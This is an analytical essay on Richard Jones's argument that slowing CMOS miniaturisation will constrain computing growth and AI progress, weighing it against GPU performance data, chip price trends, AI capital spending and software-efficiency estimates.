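Much of the disagreement is probably about what to count. A transistor alone needs less energy than a transistor and the wire it has to charge, and a whole chip also uses energy for memory and control. Perkowitz notes that moving data between processor and memory takes more energy than the processing itself. Davidson and colleagues' minimum is also low for a conventional design. A simple circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers uses 64 AND gates before it adds the results, so it would lose far more than 10 bits.

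A separate dispute concerns how little energy a conventional switch could use. Cannell argues that it needs about 1 electronvolt per bit to work reliably, about fifty times Landauer's limit of 0.02, because the random motion of atoms would obscure a weaker signal. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, an online post, counters that a machine needs that energy to hold the bit but could recover most of it afterwards. Cannell answers that no ordinary computer recovers it. They are largely addressing different questions, since the post is about what physics permits and Cannell is discussing machines that people know how to build. If he is right about those machines, Jones's factor of 1,000 shrinks to about 20 for conventional designs, or a little over four doublings.

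All of these estimates leave room for better chips. They also suggest that most of the improvement would have to come from replacing CMOS, which the industry hasn't done.

### Why the industry stays with CMOS

Jones's answer is that CMOS has been so successful that it has crowded out approaches that might have real advantages. He calls this a paradox in his 2025 essay on Soft Machines. In 2023 he wrote that the money already spent on CMOS had "locked us into a particular technology path".

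A new kind of switch has to compete with silicon, which companies have refined for decades and are still refining. American companies spent $50.2 billion on semiconductor research in 2022, and the US government spent $6 billion. A laboratory device might use a tenth of the energy and still not replace silicon, because nobody can yet make billions of them on a chip cheaply and with almost no defects. Learning how would take investment on a similar scale, which few companies will risk while silicon is still improving. Perkowitz also names the enormous investment in CMOS as an obstacle to any general change.

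Lock-in can't be the whole explanation, though, because some of the rivals have physical drawbacks. Superconducting circuits use very little energy per operation, but they work at about 4 kelvin, and removing one watt of heat at that temperature takes hundreds of watts of power. Light can carry signals quickly and with little heating, but photons are hard to store.

### The alternatives in 2026

Jones doesn't back any one successor. He lists other materials, such as carbon nanotubes and graphene, and devices that store information in the spin of electrons instead of their charge. Using single molecules as circuit parts has, he says, a "long and somewhat chequered history". He also mentions computing with DNA, and chips that imitate the brain, which does a great deal of computing for very little energy. (Perkowitz puts the brain's power at 20 watts.)

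Spin-based devices are probably the most developed new kind of hardware. Magnetic memory chips keep their contents without power, and makers of cars and aircraft already use them where that matters, but the chips can't yet compete with ordinary memory in general use. In 2026 Shahar Kvatinsky and colleagues in Israel showed that small arrays of such memory can also perform logic, which would avoid moving the data to a processor. In 2024 a Manchester group led by Marcelo Lozada-Hidalgo combined memory and logic in a single graphene device. Both are still laboratory demonstrations.

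Brain-inspired chips look closer to practical use. Perkowitz reports that a version of Intel's Loihi chip tripled the speed of matrix multiplication, the main operation in language models, using half the energy of a standard graphics chip. IBM has run language models of certain sizes on 288 linked NorthPole chips, with favourable speed and power use. Both designs save energy by keeping memory close to the processing, and Loihi saves more by working only when a signal arrives. But both still use CMOS silicon transistors, which makes them easier to adopt but leaves them subject to the limits of those transistors.

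Jones expects quantum computing to have a narrower role. In 2018 the experts he spoke to saw an advantage in specialised work such as searching large databases and breaking codes, and the leading designs still had to be cooled with liquid helium. In 2023 he wrote that for the next decade or so quantum computers would work alongside conventional ones, as accelerators for particular tasks. Such a machine could make a few calculations enormously faster without reducing the electricity that other computing uses.

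Jones's physical argument therefore applies to CMOS, not to all computation. Landauer's limit is so far below present energy use that it doesn't constrain anyone today. But a successor to CMOS would have to work outside the laboratory and then attract the kind of investment silicon has had for decades. Until one does, anyone who wants much more computing will need better-designed silicon and more electricity.

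## What Jones infers about the growth of AI, and the objections

AI developers now want more computing power than anyone can sell them. In his 2025 essay on Soft Machines, Jones describes this as a reversal. In the 1980s and 1990s the supply of computing power grew exponentially, and the opportunity lay in finding uses for it. With AI, demand grows exponentially, and he asks whether supply can match it. His argument goes like this:

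1. AI's demand for computing power is growing exponentially.
2. Miniaturisation used to supply the growth, but it has slowed markedly since 2020.
3. Specialised chips, better packaging and better software now supply much of it, but their returns may diminish.
4. The remaining option is to buy more chips, and growth of that kind is "fundamentally linear".

If all this is right, supply will eventually fall behind, and any AI progress that needs more computing power will slow. Jones doesn't predict this. In his essays on computing, he gives no date for a slowdown in AI and makes no argument about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He has also become more cautious. In January 2018 he wrote on Soft Machines that "the age of exponential growth of computer power is over". By 2025 he was calling the question "more arguable", because computing power was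 still increasing and had made large language models possible.

The evidence for growing demand is strong. In a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, said that demand had grown by a factor of 10 million. A single graphics processor (GPU) had become 5,000 times faster in 12 years, so the remaining factor of 2,000 had to come mainly from using more GPUs. That is about twelve doublings from better chips and eleven from extra ones. Moore's law would have given only six doublings in that time, so AI demand would have grown faster than Moore's law even if transistors had kept shrinking at the old pace.

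Computing power is still in short supply. 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈* reports an interview in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that every company wanted twice the computing power it had planned for and that customers were finding it extremely difficult to secure capacity for 2027.

### Where the H100's speed came from

Jones's example of progress without much miniaturisation is Nvidia's H100, one of the GPUs behind the AI boom. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and the H100 has circuits designed for this. TSMC made it with the "5 nm" process and mounted several logic and memory chips on a piece of silicon, with fast connections between them. Jones notes that only a fraction of its improvement over earlier GPUs came from Moore's law.

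In Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Dally compared the H100 with the K20X, a GPU from 2012, on the arithmetic that a trained network uses to produce answers. The K20X could do about 4 trillion operations a second, and the H100 can do 4,000 trillion. A later version of his slide, on the National Academies website, adds the newer B200, which can do 20,000 trillion.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
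|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 times | 32 times |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 times | 12.5 times |
| Better manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 times | 2 times |
| Larger area of silicon | – | 2 times |
| All together | 1,000 times | 4,800 times |

Number formats matter so much because neural networks work even with imprecise numbers. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers needs about a sixteenth as many parts as one for 32-bit numbers, so a chip can hold many more of the 8-bit circuits. Complex instructions help because a processor uses time and energy to read each instruction. If one instruction starts dozens of multiplications, that overhead hardly matters.

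A thousandfold gain is ten doublings, and the manufacturing process accounts for only a little over one of them. That supports Jones, although Nvidia's breakdown probably understates the role of miniaturisation, since smaller transistors made room for the extra circuits.

The table also partly supports his worry about diminishing returns. Going from 32 bits to 8 gave a factor of 16, or four for each halving. Going from 8 to 4 gave only another factor of two, and at most two more halvings are possible before a number is a single bit. The gain from complex instructions didn't grow between the H100 and the B200. Much of the B200's advantage comes from using twice as much silicon, which is close to buying two chips. On Dally's slide, the B200 is 5,000 times as fast as the K20X but only 1,250 times as efficient, so it must also draw about four times as much power. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*,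 on Nvidia's blog, reports Dally's view that each new processor now needs new techniques. Moore's law was easier to rely on because the industry could repeat the same step.

But the overall pace hasn't slowed yet. The B200 brought a fivefold gain in about two years, slightly faster than the average over the previous ten years. Over the full 12 years, speed on this kind of arithmetic doubled every year, whereas ordinary processors in Jones's golden age improved by 52% a year. These are Nvidia's figures for peak speed, which real programs seldom reach, and they count the switch to less precise numbers as a gain. Even so, they show that Jones's 2018 announcement was wrong for the chips that mattered most to AI.

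### What "linear" means

When Jones calls buying more chips linear, he means that twice as many chips do twice as much work at twice the cost. Computing power that rises linearly with cost can still rise exponentially over time. If a company doubles its spending on chips every year, its computing power also doubles every year, even if the chips never improve.

Unlike growth under Moore's law, this growth requires customers to spend more. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years. After ten years it has halved five times, so a customer who spends the same amount each year can buy 32 times as much computing power as before. If the price stays fixed, the same increase takes 32 times the spending, and a customer who began at $1 billion a year would have to spend $32 billion a year.

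So Jones's word is accurate only if chip prices are fixed and spending is constant, and neither is true at present. Under those conditions, a company adds the same number of chips each year, and its total grows in a straight line until the old ones wear out.

### How fast computing has become cheaper

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, the economists Coyle and Hampton (2023) asked whether slower progress in computers could explain weak productivity growth since the mid-2000s. They used benchmark scores and prices to calculate the cost of a given amount of computation on processors and GPUs. They found that this cost had fallen about a hundredfold between 2000 and 2022, and concluded that computing power was not what held productivity back.

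Coyle and Hampton also disagree with Jones's date of 2004 for the break, which comes from a chart for single cores. They looked at whole chips as well, measuring how many tasks a chip can finish in a given time, which accounts for extra cores. On that measure, performance kept improving at about the old rate until around 2015.

Their paper supports Jones more than its summary does, though. According to the summary, the fall in cost slowed only from the mid-2010s, but their table shows it slowing after 2005 as well. The table labels its rates as percentages, but they are base-10 logarithms. Converted, they show the cost of computing on ordinary processors falling by 36% a year in 2000–2005, 19% a year in the next decade and 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. (The last figure is an average over four tests, and on one of them the cost rose.) For GPUs, the fall slowed from 28% a year before 2015 to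 17% a year afterwards.

Applied to the ten-year example, the rates for 2015–2022 give these results:

| Price of computing | Computing power after ten years at constant spending | Spending needed for 32 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 2 years | 32 times | no increase |
| Halves every 3.7 years (GPUs) | 6.5 times | 5 times |
| Halves every 21 years (ordinary processors) | 1.4 times | 23 times |
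| Stays fixed | no increase | 32 times |

GPUs are the right comparison for AI, and they are far from Jones's linear case. Coyle and Hampton probably understate the gains for AI, because they measured GPUs using only a 32-bit number format and so left out the gains from shorter formats. Jones could fairly reply that even GPU prices were taking nearly twice as long to halve as they had before 2015. The data also end in 2022, before the AI boom made GPUs scarce.

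### How long spending can keep growing

Since prices aren't falling fast enough to meet the demand, companies have been spending much more. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, lists capital spending plans for 2026 of $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. That adds up to as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, gives a slightly lower total of more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level two years earlier.

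Growth of 80% a year can't last long. It would take the four companies' spending to $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.4 trillion in 2028 and nearly $8 trillion in 2030. By 2033 they would be spending more than the roughly $30 trillion a year that the whole US economy now produces.

The strain is already visible. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Their capital spending was greater than the cash their businesses brought in, so they have to use savings, borrow or raise money from investors. Microsoft was the exception among the big spenders. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value on 30 October, partly because of worries about this spending.

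Several banks expect AI capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. If they mean roughly the same companies, growth would slow to about 35%. With GPU prices falling 17% a year, 80% growth in spending buys 2.2 times as much computing power each year, and 35% growth buys 1.6 times as much. If spending stopped growing altogether, the amount would still rise by about 20% a year. (These sums treat all capital spending as if it went on chips, although much of it pays for buildings and power.)

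Jones is therefore right that buying more chips can't keep up for much longer with demand that grows fourfold a year. Growth would then be slower but still exponential for as long as chips keep getting cheaper, and would become linear only if they stop getting cheaper.

### Getting more from the same chips

Software can make up part of the difference. Researchers use "effective compute" to mean computing power adjusted for better software. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the operations, effective compute has doubled. In 2018 Jones expected programmers to pay more attention to efficiency once hardware stopped improving by itself, and in 2025 he listed software among the main sources of growth.

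The disagreement is about how much further software can raise effective compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate about 13 orders of magnitude, or ten trillion times. They compare a person's lifetime of learning, which they estimate takes 10²⁴ operations, with a future AI model trained on 10²⁹. The model uses 100,000 times as many, so if each operation is equally useful, matching the person's efficiency would gain five orders of magnitude. They then add between 4 and 12 more, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible way to learn. The total is between 9 and 17, with a midpoint of 13.

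That number is very uncertain. It depends on treating an operation in a brain as equivalent to one in a chip, and more than half of it rests on a judgement of how far the brain falls short of the ideal. The note is presented as rough. It also concerns where progress would have to stop, and gives little indication of how fast anyone will get there. Still, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a billion and leave room for a ten-thousandfold gain, which is more than the total gain during Jones's golden age.

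Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip production could grow by another five orders of magnitude without leaving the Earth, but their calculations somewhat support Jones. After the first hundredfold increase, AI chips would use 10–30% of the world's electricity. The rest would need a 3,000-fold increase in the energy people capture, mostly from sunlight.

Recent evidence on software is mixed. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. METR saw no strong diminishing returns. However,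 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was ambiguous.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up from AI, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the company's long-term trend, and the company credited this to more computing power and more investment in the organisation. If that is the usual explanation for AI's rapid gains in 2026, progress depends heavily on spending that can't keep growing at its present rate. If Anthropic's experience is more typical, AI may keep improving quickly after the growth in chips slows.

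The two explanations are hard to separate, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. A chip shortage may even help a little. Pichai said that some constraint pushes Google's researchers to find more efficient methods. Jones would probably answer that software research will follow Eroom's law too, with each improvement costing more than the last. He may be right in the long run, but METR's findings show no sign of it so far.

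In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites a study of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. In each field, people used exponentially more computing power, but performance improved only linearly. If that holds for AI generally, slower growth in computing power would hold AI back more than Jones suggests, because even exponential growth brings only steady progress.

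However, whether improvement looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are built so that a lead of 400 points always means odds of about ten to one. If a player gains 400 points every decade, their rating rises linearly, but their odds of beating someone who stayed at their original rating grow exponentially. Thorstad's evidence is a good reason not to equate a thousand times more computing with a thousand times more intelligence, but it doesn't show that the gains are small.

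### Simulating a brain

Jones made an argument about the limits of computing power in 2014, before he wrote about Moore's law. In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, he concluded that no computer will simulate the brain of anyone now alive, but he was less certain whether such a simulation is possible in principle.

Jones points out that an engineer can simulate a phone's processor without following every atom, because its designers made the circuits so that small physical differences don't affect the 0s and 1s. Nobody designed the brain, so he sees no reason to expect its information processing to be so cleanly separated from its physical details. The brain's cells process information through protein molecules that change shape, and the connections between cells change physically as the brain learns. He therefore thinks a faithful simulation would have to work at the level of molecules, which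 would take more computing power than he could foresee any advance providing.

The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about a future populated by simulated brains, replied in *Reply to Jones on Ems*. He argues that evolution does produce separate parts with distinct functions, such as organs. In his view, a brain processes signals, and anything that does this reliably has to keep those signals separate from the many other motions of its molecules, so a simulation needs only the signals and the rules that turn inputs into outputs. As evidence, he cites the artificial ears that about 200,000 people had, which work without copying the molecules of real ones.

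Hanson is right that being made of molecules doesn't by itself mean that every molecule in the brain matters, since bones and lungs are made of molecules too. But an artificial ear replaces a part that passes signals on, not one that stores a lifetime of memories, and Jones's argument is strongest for the changes that learning makes in the brain. Until someone knows which of those changes matter, nobody can say how much computing power simulating a brain would need. Present AI systems don't depend on the answer, because their developers train them on data rather than copying a brain.

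### Waiting for the next technology

Jones says the wide readership of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts a singularity, gives brain simulation more credit than it deserves. Kurzweil also has an answer to the end of Moore's law. In his view, silicon chips are only the latest in a series of computing technologies, after mechanical calculators, electrical relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He argues that each took over as the one before it neared its limits, so exponential growth continued from one technology to the next.

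An investor's blog post, *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), applies this view to AI. It argues that GPUs have taken over from ordinary processors, that chips built only for neural networks will come next, and that businesses should plan on another 20 years of the same growth.

Jones accepts some of this. He thinks every technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then roughly exponentially, then levelling off as it reaches a physical or economic limit. He also agrees that new technologies can carry on where old ones stop. His example is steam power, whose efficiency rose exponentially for much of the nineteenth century until it neared a limit set by thermodynamics. Internal combustion engines and electric motors then drove further growth. But somebody has to invent the next technology and make it work, and extrapolating from earlier technologies can't guarantee that this will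 happen in time.

GPUs are a doubtful example of a successor, because they use the same CMOS transistors as the processors they replaced. They gave computing a new design and several years of very fast gains, but they share silicon's limits on size and heat. A successor in Kurzweil's sense would have to replace the transistor itself, as the transistor replaced the vacuum tube. Possible replacements were still mostly in laboratories in 2026.
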